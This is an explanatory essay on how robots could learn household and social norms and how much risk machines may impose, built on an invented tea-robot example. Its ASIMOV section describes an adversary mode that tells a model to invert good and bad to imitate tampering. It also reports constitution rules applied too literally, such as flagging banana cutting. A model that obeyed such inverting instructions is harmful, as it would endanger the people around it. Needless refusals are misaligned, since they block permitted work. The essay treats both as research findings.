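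Suppose the robot shows the woman pairs of recorded trips, one behind the sofa and one past the boy, and she prefers the trip behind the sofa nine times out of ten. The standard way to turn such comparisons into a reward uses the same exponential formula as the mat:

P(she prefers A to B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

If people prefer trip A to trip B 90% of the time, the difference between the trips' scores, r(A) − r(B), is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. With enough comparisons, developers can train a program, called a reward model, to predict the scores of trips that nobody has rated. They then train the robot to choose actions with high scores.

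This method produces a penalty that other benefits can outweigh, whereas the method used for the mat produces a prohibition. If passing the boy saves effort worth 3 points, the robot will pass him, because the penalty is only 2.2. That may be right when it is carrying a cup of cold water, but for boiling tea the family would probably want a limit that no amount of saved effort can outweigh. Scobee and Sastry developed their method partly because a hard constraint suits collisions with pedestrians better than a penalty does.

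Researchers have used human comparisons for self-driving cars, robot arms and language models. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) see two difficulties with this method: it needs a lot of human judgements, and nobody can read the resulting reward model to find out what it has learned.

In *From social interaction to ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil propose a more gradual route, in which a machine develops socially acceptable behaviour by interacting with people. They think this requires social rewards, but that a plain reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, is too limited to use them well. They suggest giving the machine something like needs, which would connect rewards to higher-level goals for both acting and communicating.

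In the invented example of the tea robot, a plain learner that loses a point when the woman frowns at the beaker would become slightly less likely to bring it again. A robot with a need for her approval would have a reason to find out what was wrong. It could ask whether the trouble was the cup, the temperature or the wait, and learn from one answer what might otherwise take dozens of frowns. The proposal is a roadmap of questions and possible experiments, so it gives no evidence yet that a robot raised this way would behave better than one trained on comparisons.

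### Norms that switch on and off

A robot using any of these methods can learn the right norm and apply it in the wrong place. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, proposes that context activates the human norms that apply to it. On this view, when a person walks into a room, features of the scene bring a few relevant norms to mind, without a search through everything the person knows about good behaviour. For the tea robot, a sleeping husband would activate "be quiet" and visitors would activate "use the good china". The boy on the floor would activate norms about hot drinks that don't apply when he is at school.

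The robot therefore has to learn which situations call for which norms, and this takes more data than learning a single list. Seeing twenty people walk round the mat on a Friday doesn't tell it what people do on a Tuesday. The robot also has to recognise the situation correctly. Even if it has learned to be quiet around sleeping people, it won't be quiet if it mistakes the sleeping husband for a pile of blankets.

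Malle's approach gives robots a set of norms at the start and keeps improving it through interaction with people. Because the robot already knows some norms, it avoids the worst problems of learning by breaking them. A model trained on a large amount of human writing could supply the starting set.

### EgoNormia: what models have absorbed

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) tested how much models have already learned about the norms of physical situations. The benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 short first-person videos. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, and the model has to choose what the person filming should do next. Keeping away follows norms about safety, but helping follows norms about cooperation. The best answer is to get to dry ground first.

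A model wrote the correct action for each video, along with three alternatives that would make sense if some detail of the scene were different. The fifth option is "none". The researchers then removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. Two people checked every remaining question, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. A model being tested picks the best action and the best justification for it. In a separate task, it marks every sensible action, not just the best one.

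| | Best action and justification both right |
|---|---|
| Humans | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Always choosing the same option | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without the video | 22.1% |

The human score shows that people agree on the answers to these questions, but the checking procedure favoured questions with agreed answers. So the score doesn't show that people agree on 92% of the choices that come up in a living room.

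Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 tasks to see what went wrong. More than 70% of the errors came from reasoning badly about norms, and fewer than 25% came from failing to see what was in the video. The better models made a larger share of their errors when deciding which of two norms mattered more. The tea robot needs this ability to weigh serving the tea hot against keeping hot things away from the boy.

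When the researchers looked up similar cases in EgoNormia and gave them to the model with the question, its performance rose by 10% on questions it hadn't seen and nearly doubled on videos of robots. Examples given at the moment of decision can therefore supply some of the missing knowledge without retraining the model.

These models are several generations old, so the 53.7% is a poor guide to how current ones would score. A higher score might also hide a weakness found in a newer experiment. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an option describing an action visible in the video to 543 EgoNormia questions. Models chose this option much more often than they should have, and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action didn't have this effect. The models apparently tended to confuse what was happening in the scene with what they ought to do. If the boy's mother is lifting him onto the sofa, a robot with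 this tendency might decide to lift him too.

Choosing from a list is also easier than working a norm into a plan. *AIRIS* (2026) compares EgoNormia with NormAct, a benchmark in which a model must discover an unstated social constraint and still reach its goal. The paper also describes SONAR, a control system for social robots that combines explicit reasoning with norms learned for particular contexts, though only in conversations.

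### Writing the rules down: the ASIMOV study

What a model has learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can inspect. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to turn some of that knowledge into a robot constitution, a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language that developers give to the model controlling a robot. They also built a benchmark called ASIMOV to measure whether the rules improve a model's judgement. Both the constitution and the benchmark required many situations in which a robot could do something bad.

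The process began with harmless frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. For each frame, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table. An image generator, Imagen 3, then drew the change into the picture. Gemini next wrote several contexts for the new image and, for each one, instructions that would be good, neutral or bad to follow. The same instruction can be right in one context and wrong in another. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dining table.

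A second set of questions came from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. Gemini turned cases from 2023 into short scenes told by the injured person or somebody nearby, and paired them with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one, a 51-year-old man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the bad instruction is to forget the guard. To make a question harder, a model added a detail to the scene that should reverse the answer.

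While Gemini was writing instructions for each altered image, it also wrote rules that would prevent the bad instructions. For the image with the chainsaw, it wrote, "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Gemini wrote thousands of rules this way, many of them nearly identical. A merging program kept a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict with the other rules.

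Next, a model generated a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For instance, a ban on injuring humans could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule allows harm that prevents greater harm. For the tea robot, "never carry hot drinks near a child" might gain an exception for drinks in a closed flask.

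People joined the process at the end, voting on whether instructions were desirable. The benchmark has 1,140 of these human labels, more than two-thirds of them for the generated images. A model's score is the percentage of its verdicts that match the voters'. The score therefore measures agreement with a particular group of people, and Sermanet and colleagues say anyone who deploys a constitution should repeat the vote with the people it will affect.

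### What the constitutions added

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, all using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored each in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, in which the model received an instruction to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The adversary mode imitates a model that somebody has tampered with. These are some of the results:

| | Normal | Adversary | Average |
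|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same rules after 5 rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after 10 rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws after 10 rounds | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

The best average is 84.3%, compared with 58.6% for a model without a constitution, but most of the difference comes from the adversary mode. In normal use, the gain is only 4.1 points. Part of that gain may be luck, because Sermanet and colleagues picked the winner from hundreds of candidates, and with about 1,140 labels each score has a margin of error of roughly two points. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the model without a constitution had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether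 it breaks a given rule.

Amendment raised the score of the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before amendment, the model did worse in normal use with these rules than with no rules. But amendment lowered the score of Asimov's laws, three short rules written for fiction in 1942. Before amendment, Asimov's laws had scored higher than the generated rules in both modes, so rules generated from the bottom up aren't automatically better than rules written by hand.

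The winning constitution also runs to about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. This makes it slow to use and hard for a family to check, which weakens the main argument for writing rules down. The extra length mostly protects against tampering. A two-line constitution called "Good Person", amended once, scored 88.8% in normal use, slightly better than the winner, but only 61.3% in adversary mode. Such a short rule relies on the model's own idea of goodness, so it fails when somebody reverses that idea, whereas a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" does not depend on it.

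Some failures came from applying rules too literally. In a live test over a video call, the model flagged cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. One generated rule prohibited robots from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues would let users delete this rule, though they note that a hospital might want to keep it.

### Which rules are worth writing down

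Gemini 1.5 Pro is now very old, and newer models have presumably absorbed more of what these constitutions contain, but written guidance still helps them in some conditions. In the kitchen tests by Farag and colleagues, safety advice and a self-review helped Gemini 3 Pro, largely by prompting it to use knowledge it already had. In NormGym, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate by 47 points, because it could not have learned from its training which door this café allowed.

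The best ASIMOV constitution added only 4 points in normal use, probably because it repeated much that Gemini had already learned. Another hundred lines about chainsaws and knives would likely add little for the tea robot. The rules most worth distilling are those only this household can supply: nobody walks on the mat, the woman drinks from her own cup, and hot drinks stay in the kitchen while the boy is on the floor. After watching the family for a week, the robot could propose each rule in a sentence, and the family could correct it before the robot acted on it.

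## Why might learned norms be a poor guide to acceptable behaviour?

A robot can learn a household's habits accurately and still behave badly by following them. Suppose everyone in the family sometimes carries hot coffee past the boy when in a hurry, but would object to anyone else doing it. A robot that learned only from their movements would learn to treat hot drinks near the boy as acceptable.

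### What people do and what they approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two often agree, which makes them easy to confuse. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri similarly distinguishes expecting others to behave in a certain way from believing that others think one ought to. A robot needs injunctive norms to judge what is acceptable, but its camera mostly records what people do.

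Cialdini and colleagues showed how far people's behaviour can differ from what they approve of. They put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car in a hospital parking garage that had no bins, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. When the researchers had cleaned the floor, 11% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 41% when the researchers had covered the floor with litter. In some trials an assistant also dropped a handbill in front of the visitor to draw attention to the floor, and in the littered garage 54% of these visitors then littered. A robot that copied this majority would have littered too, even though most people in the country disapproved of littering.

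American drivers report a similar gap. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, surveyed about 2,700 of them:

| | Call it very or extremely dangerous | Did it in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a text or email on a hand-held phone | 91% | 38% |
| Sending a text or email | 93% | 28% |
| Driving while drowsy | 95% | 20% |
| Driving after drinking | 93% | 7% |

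For drowsy driving, 98% also said that people important to them would disapprove.

For speeding, by contrast, what drivers do is fairly close to what they approve of, but both differ from the law. About half of the drivers had recently driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, and speeding met with less disapproval than any other risky behaviour in the survey. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), many drivers accept about 10 mph over the limit and often see driving slower than the surrounding traffic as a problem. A car that learned its speed from other drivers might therefore break the law even if those drivers approved of how it drove.

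Tesla once offered a setting that let its cars roll slowly through an all-way stop if they detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby (*Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*). Engineers programmed this behaviour, so it wasn't a learned norm, but many human drivers do the same. According to Consumer Reports, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles after two meetings with the American road safety regulator, although the company knew of no related crashes or injuries. Fortune (2023) reports a later recall of nearly 363,000 Teslas, partly because the software didn't always follow speed limits. These recalls are evidence of what a regulator will accept, but the public might have been more lenient.

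One reply is that a robot should learn from how people react to a violation, not from how often it happens. Malle argues in his Robohub article that children learn this way, taking a severe reaction as the sign of a strict rule and a mild reaction or none as the sign of a mere convenience. This would help the tea robot if the boy's mother snapped at an uncle who walked past with his coffee. But drivers often text when nobody is there to react. The robot can also ask people what they approve of, as Zhang and Steinbach did, though people tend to judge their own conduct generously. In the same survey, 78% of drivers thought they drove more safely than others, and 1% thought they drove less safely.

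### One habit, two reasons

Even a habit that everyone approves of can be hard to extend to new situations. When 20 people walk round the mat between the kitchen and the armchair, the mat may be slippery, or somebody may pray on it. The two explanations give the same advice to people walking past, but different advice elsewhere:

| | If the mat is slippery | If the mat is for prayer |
|---|---|---|
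| The robot's wheels grip well | It may cross | It should stay off |
| Somebody fixes a non-slip pad underneath | People start to cross | People still go round |
| A visitor steps on it | The family warns him | The family is offended |
| Tea drips on it | The robot may drive on to wipe it up | The robot should ask first |

Bayes' rule shows why more walks may not settle the matter. It gives the odds between two explanations after some observations:

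P(prayer | walks) / P(slippery | walks) = [P(prayer) / P(slippery)] × [P(walks | prayer) / P(walks | slippery)]

The last fraction compares how well each explanation predicts the walks. If the mat is so slippery that practically nobody would cross it, both explanations predict that everyone goes round, and the fraction is close to 1. The robot could then watch a thousand more people and its odds would barely change. If the mat is only slightly slippery, somebody will eventually cross it, so a long enough record would help.

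Cialdini and colleagues faced the same difficulty. People litter more in a littered place, but this could be because they follow the apparent norm, because they imitate others, or because one more piece of paper does less harm there. To separate these explanations, the researchers had an assistant drop a handbill on the floor of a clean garage. Imitation predicts more littering in that case, and so does the idea that the floor is already spoiled. The norm explanation predicts less, because a single handbill draws attention to how clean everyone else has kept the floor. Littering fell from 14% to 6%. That drop was not statistically significant by itself, but the overall pattern across the clean and littered garages was.

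The tea robot could also experiment, but driving onto a prayer mat to see who objects would be a poor way to find out. Asking for the reason along with the rule would be better. The rule "nobody walks on the mat" leaves both columns of the table open. If the person adds "because my husband prays on it", the robot can also work out what to do about a spill.

### The Moral Machine

People who understand each other's reasons may still disagree. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest attempt to measure such disagreement about how machines should behave. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. The car could stay on course and kill one group of characters, or swerve and kill another. Visitors chose which group to spare, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. The dilemmas varied the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social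 status, whether they were people or pets, whether they were in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.6 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

For each characteristic, Awad and colleagues calculated the probability that visitors spared characters with it, minus the probability that they spared characters with its opposite. The difference for young over old was 0.49. Visitors always spared one group and sacrificed the other, so they spared the young about three times in four (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49). The three strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young over old.

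The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. Respondents favoured high-status characters more strongly in countries with more unequal incomes, and were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally in countries where the rule of law was weaker.

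Critics object that counting votes on a dilemma can't establish what is right. One of Awad and colleagues' results supports them: respondents tended to spare executives over homeless people, and a car programmed to do that would be hard to defend. A German government commission had already ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences, sparing the young. The huge sample makes the estimate of that preference very precise, with a standard error of only 0.0008, but it can't settle whether Germany should follow the preference.

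Awad and colleagues write that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, and that their respondents chose to take part and may not represent their countries. But they argue that people won't buy or tolerate cars whose ethics they reject, so a government that overrides a strong preference should be ready to explain why. They also found reason for some optimism. Among nearly 493,000 respondents who filled in a survey about themselves, groups that differed in age, education, sex, income, politics or religion did not lean in opposite directions.

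The dilemmas also leave out most of what a robot has to decide. Each character's identity and fate were certain, whereas the tea robot has to deal with small risks and conflicting wishes. People can disagree widely about ordinary risks, even within one country. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety identified five attitudes to speeding from a survey of more than 16,000 American drivers, ranging from strict compliance (21%) to the view that the driver should decide (16%). The largest group, who think that both rules and context matter, made up only 26%. A car that drove at the average preferred speed might suit none of these groups.

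### When a robot does the same thing

Almost everything a robot can learn by watching people concerns what people may do, and some of it won't apply to robots. A guest who stood silently in the corner all evening would seem strange, but the family may want the robot to do exactly that. The woman might let the boy's mother help her wash, but not a machine with a camera.

Psychologists study this by asking people to judge the same decision made by a human and by a machine. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's, and it made no difference whether the AI made the decision or only recommended it. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life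 support, and also in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator because the patient demanded it.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on how general the double standard is. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz) reports three studies of a national security dilemma in which people seemed to apply the same norms to artificial agents as to humans but blamed them to different degrees. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever broke the norm, whether human or machine. The wording of a story can also affect the results. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, ratings of robots and humans followed similar patterns only after the researchers removed references to mental states and clarified a question.

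So a designer can't just take human norms and make them a fixed amount stricter. In the study by Laakasuo and colleagues, approval may have been lower partly because participants believed the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. If that is right, people might let a robot that has carried tea safely for two years do things they wouldn't let a new one do. Evidence about robots in homes would be more useful than further experiments on life support, and more of it should appear as people buy these robots.

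One robot's lapse may also lower people's opinions of other robots. The first study in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that a chatbot's wrongdoing affected opinions of chatbots in general about as much as a human assistant's affected opinions of human assistants. A second study, with 684 participants, gave the wrongdoer a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. The effect persisted for AIs but not for humans. A family that forgives an uncle for being careless with his coffee may therefore be less forgiving of a robot, and may also trust the neighbour's robot less.

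### People missing from the data

Of the 3,561 people who completed the survey, Zhang and Steinbach analysed only the responses of the 2,699 who had a licence and had driven in the past month. That makes sense for a study of drivers, but a car that learned acceptable speeds from those responses would not take into account the views of children or of adults who only walk or cycle, although a speeding car can kill them too.

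When a robot learns an average preference that doesn't suit a minority, more data of the same kind won't correct the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot learns from 100 people how much room to leave when it passes. Ninety-seven are happy with half a metre, and three, who use walking frames, need one and a half. The average is 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.53 metres. With a million people in the same proportions, the robot would arrive at 0.53 metres again, with much greater confidence. It would have to learn separately from people with walking frames, and somebody would first have to realise that they needed a different rule.

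Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, prompted an early dispute over this question. Its developers had trained it on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made largely by American crowd workers. Visitors could type in a situation and get a short verdict, such as that it was rude or wrong, and they soon found that some verdicts were prejudiced. Zeerak Talat and other language researchers objected that Delphi averaged the opinions of an unrepresentative group and presented the result as ethics. The developers replied that Delphi was an experiment in describing people's moral judgements, not a source of moral advice. That defence is reasonable for an experiment, but it would not apply to a robot that acted on the verdicts.

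Newer benchmarks can hide disagreement in another way. EgoNormia, the video test by Rezaei and colleagues, has one agreed best answer to each question, so its scores can't show whether a model sides with one culture over another where they disagree.

A norm can also be unjust even when the data include everyone. In 1955, bus drivers in Montgomery, Alabama, ordered Black passengers to give up their seats to white passengers, and police arrested Rosa Parks when she refused. A machine that had observed those buses would have easily learned the rule. Learning from reactions, the remedy suggested for texting drivers, would have made things worse, because an arrest is a severe reaction and the machine would have learned that the rule was strict.

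The best reply is that people burdened by an unjust norm usually object to it, and a model trained on a wide range of writing will have those objections in its training data. From such a model, the tea robot could learn that the family's habit of serving the paid carer last is unkind. But the model has to give that argument more weight than the family's daily practice, and counting how often each view occurs gives it no reason to.

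### Robots can hold norms in place

Norms change, so a robot trained on old data will follow outdated ones. Regular retraining solves this as long as people learn their norms only from each other. But once robots are common, people may also learn norms from them, and retraining may no longer be enough.

People take such cues from each other. Zhang and Steinbach found that drivers who thought risky driving was common in their neighbourhood were more likely to report it themselves. This is only a correlation, and people may overstate how common a habit is to excuse their own. The littering experiments are better evidence because the researchers controlled what people saw. In a second one, Cialdini and colleagues left between 0 and 16 handbills on a path in an amusement park. With none on the ground, 18% of visitors dropped theirs. With one, 10% did, a difference that could have been due to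 chance. The share rose to about 40% on the most littered paths. FORRT's *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering, but even a single piece of litter could encourage people to add to it.

A simple model shows what copying by robots could do. Suppose drivers come to want traffic 10 mph slower than it is. Each year, every human driver moves halfway from last year's average speed to the preferred one, while every self-driving car matches last year's average. If s is the share of self-driving cars, the gap between actual and preferred speed shrinks each year by the factor

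1 − 0.5 × (1 − s)

Without self-driving cars, the gap halves each year, falling from 10 mph to 1.25 mph after three years. If 80% of cars drive themselves, the gap shrinks by only 10% a year and is still 7.3 mph after three years. The cars have copied people accurately and their training is up to date, yet they have kept the old norm largely in place. These numbers are invented, and real drivers can also bring about change in other ways, such as voting for lower speed limits.

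A manufacturer could avoid this by making its cars drive at the speed people say they want, which might make the change happen sooner. But it would then be choosing which norm to promote, with a fleet large enough to establish that norm. Data collected afterwards would show people driving more slowly, and it would be hard to tell whether they had come to prefer this or were stuck behind the manufacturer's cars.

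### How far the remedies go

More recordings of daily life would help a robot keep up with changing norms, and recordings from homes with robots would show which norms apply to machines. But designers need something other than more recordings to settle disagreements, judge whether a prevailing norm is fair, or work out which of several possible reasons explains a habit.

A robot can start by considering several explanations instead of picking the most likely one. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the mat being slippery and 10% to its being a prayer mat. Crossing saves 1 unit of effort, and driving over a prayer mat would do 20 units of harm. The expected harm of crossing is 0.1 × 20 = 2, more than the effort saved, so the robot goes round. It would keep doing so until the probability of a prayer mat fell below 5%. It doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because going round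 is acceptable under both. This works well when there is a harmless option that takes little effort. It fails if the true reason isn't among the explanations the robot considers, and it also requires somebody to set the harm value of 20.

When the explanations call for opposite actions, as with the tea stain, the robot can defer to a person. This works for an occasional question about a mat, but becomes impractical if the robot defers whenever anyone might object. If an action affects five people and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the robot would stop for about two in three such actions. It also has to choose whom to ask. The woman will probably say yes to hot tea and the boy's mother will probably say no, so the choice largely decides the answer.

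Consulting everyone affected beforehand is the most promising remedy, because people can be asked about their reasons, about robots in particular, and about what they approve of instead of what they do. But the answers depend on how the questions are worded, so a company could probably word them to get the answer it wanted. Zhang and Steinbach found that 47% of drivers supported cameras that automatically ticket anyone driving more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets. In the AAA Foundation's other survey, nearly three in four respondents supported automated enforcement in places with a high potential for speed-related crashes.

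Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn child does. He adds that a robot with a narrow role, such as helping in a home for the elderly, has far fewer norms to learn than a person. This makes consultation manageable in a single household, where the robot could ask the woman, her husband, the boy's mother and the carer, though they might disagree. His answer is much less helpful for a delivery robot on a pavement, because most of the people it could run into are strangers who never agreed to have it there.

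## How much risk may a machine impose, and on whom?

When a delivery robot runs into a stranger on the pavement, it harms someone who gains nothing from the delivery. Its manufacturer may know that this happens on one trip in 50,000, but that figure doesn't show whether it is rare enough, or whether it is fair if most of the people hit are slow walkers. Somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable and who may bear it. *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems* (2023), a DATE conference session, points out that assessing risk at runtime implies such moral decisions.

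*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a Google patent in which a self-driving car is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. The car could move over to see better. To decide whether to move, it rates how bad each possible outcome would be, multiplies each rating by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle is rated 20,000 and has a probability of 0.01%, so it adds 2 to the total. Interfering with a planned right turn is rated 50. These example ratings treat one collision as being as bad as 400 spoiled turns, and the car could not use sensor data to check whether that ratio is right.

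### Four criteria for "safe enough"

Engineers have several standard risk acceptance criteria. The examples for the tea robot are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | For the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further is out of proportion to the benefit | Fit a £5 lid that stops nine spills in ten, but not a £20,000 arm that stops one more in a hundred |
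| At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB, from the French) | Be no more dangerous than whatever the new system replaces | Spill no more often than the person who used to carry the tea |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Add very little to the lowest death rate of any age group | Keep each person's risk of being killed by the robot below 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm overall than people doing the same job | Cause fewer and milder burns, across all homes, than human carriers do |

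ALARP has no fixed pass mark, so a robot that spills far less often than any human must still have the lid if the lid is cheap. Simon Burton's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), a University of York blog post, uses this reasoning against relying on accident statistics alone. If good engineering practice could make a car much safer than the average driver, matching the average driver may not be enough. But to judge whether a safety measure is disproportionately expensive, somebody first has to decide how much preventing a burn is worth.

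Under GAMAB and positive risk balance, whether a robot passes depends on what it is compared with. A robot that spills on one trip in 5,000 fails if it replaces the boy's mother, who spills on one in 8,000, but easily passes if it replaces the old woman, who spills on one in 300. Regulators of automated cars have mostly chosen human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds this baseline in both UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules, but only the EU ties the criteria to the system's own operational design domain. That matters because a car that drives itself only on motorways would look safer than it is if its makers compared it with people driving on every kind of road.

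MEM comes from railway engineering. It starts from the death rate of children between about 5 and 15, conventionally 2 in 10,000 a year, and usually lets a new system add a twentieth of that. The resulting limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for each person, which would allow ten deaths a year among a million people who live with the robot. A presentation announced in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025) argues that all four criteria are inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature safety-critical car systems. It proposes a target of effectively no incidents across the whole fleet.

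### What an average hides

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to estimate a car's overall risk by adding up the risks from every scenario in its operational design domain, but the total doesn't show who gets hurt.

Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers kill 100 people a year on a country's motorways, ten of them road workers. Automated cars replace them and kill 70 a year, but 30 of these are road workers, because the cars often fail to recognise people in reflective clothing. Total deaths have fallen, so the risk balance is positive, but the risk to road workers has tripled. Burton describes a similar case in a University of York post and doubts that a court or the public would tolerate such a car.

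A machine can also harm people nowhere near it. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) discusses robotaxis that got in the way of emergency services and so endangered patients waiting elsewhere. The paper adopts a proposal by Koopman and Widen to treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, such as staying out of emergency lanes, instead of a total risk to minimise. A company then can't make up for blocking an ambulance by preventing a few collisions.

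MEM protects each person separately because it limits individual risk. But none of the four criteria requires that the people at risk benefit from the machine or agree to it.

### Chosen and imposed risks

If the woman asks for hot tea and knows that the robot spills on one trip in 5,000, she chooses that risk in exchange for something she wants. The boy faces a risk that somebody else chose, and he gets nothing in return. Many people would accept a higher risk of a spill on her lap than on his head, even if the burns were equally bad.

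A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be unworkable, because nobody could drive a car or carry soup through a restaurant. A better defence of everyday risks is that they are mutual, as when each driver endangers the others slightly and gets the same freedom in return. This defence is strong between two drivers, weaker between a driver and a child who only walks, and very weak for a delivery robot whose owner is at home waiting for a parcel.

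People can also bring a risk on themselves. IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from a Japanese traffic safety association, considers a person who dashes in front of an automated car. The car could swerve and hit a wall or a pedestrian on the pavement. The guidelines give priority to the passenger and the pedestrian, because neither took such a risk. This reasoning is harder to apply to a four-year-old who runs after a toy car, because he doesn't know he is taking a risk.

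### For whom does the robot decide?

Suppose the tea robot has a full cup and an unsteady hand. If it lets the tea go lukewarm, the woman always loses 2 units of comfort. If it serves the tea hot, there is a 1% chance of a scald, which counts as a loss of 100. Hot tea has the lower expected loss, 0.01 × 100 = 1 compared with 2, but a cautious woman may still prefer lukewarm tea because it rules out the scald.

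Her robot's manufacturer faces 100,000 such choices. Its customers lose 200,000 units in total with lukewarm tea and about 100,000 with hot tea. If the scalds are independent of each other, the hot-tea total will be between 94,000 and 106,000 about 95% of the time. There is then practically no chance that hot tea will turn out worse overall, so the manufacturer will want its robots to serve it.

A machine that can't be morally responsible for its decisions makes them on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The people could be low-level agents, such as the user or the kind of person the machine replaces, or high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who control the choices of many machines at once.

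Designers usually program a machine to maximise the expected value of its goals. This makes it risk neutral, meaning that the spread of possible outcomes doesn't affect its choices. Thoma argues that risk neutrality looks like a technical default but tacitly assumes the high-level view, on which the machine acts for designers or regulators rather than for individual users.

The woman might prefer lukewarm tea because she thinks a scald is worse than 100. If she would put it at 300, the expected loss from hot tea is 3, and even a risk-neutral robot should serve it lukewarm. Thoma is interested in people who accept the values and still prefer the safer option, which she calls pure risk aversion. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Every life counts equally, and the gamble saves 1.5 people on average. She thinks many people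 would still choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Over a hundred such emergencies, however, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people and gambling saves about 150, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

A designer who wants a cautious machine can replace the expected loss with another measure of risk. These are four common ones, applied to the tea:

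| Measure | Lukewarm tea | Hot tea | The robot serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2 | 1 | Hot |
| Worst possible loss | 2 | 100 | Lukewarm |
| Loss exceeded at most 5% of the time (value at risk) | 2 | 0 | Hot |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases (conditional value at risk) | 2 | 20 | Lukewarm |

The third measure leaves out the scald because it happens less than 5% of the time. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the ranking of possible paths for an automated car also depends on the measure used. No path is best under every measure, and the ranking changes with how much risk the designer accepts.

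### Arguments for each side

One argument for following the user's attitude to risk is that users have to live with what their machine does, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a gamble they would have refused. Thoma also appeals to liberal neutrality, the idea that companies and governments shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. By that principle, robots should let people set their own level of caution. If the designer doesn't know a user's attitude, Thoma suggests that an attractive rule is to use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

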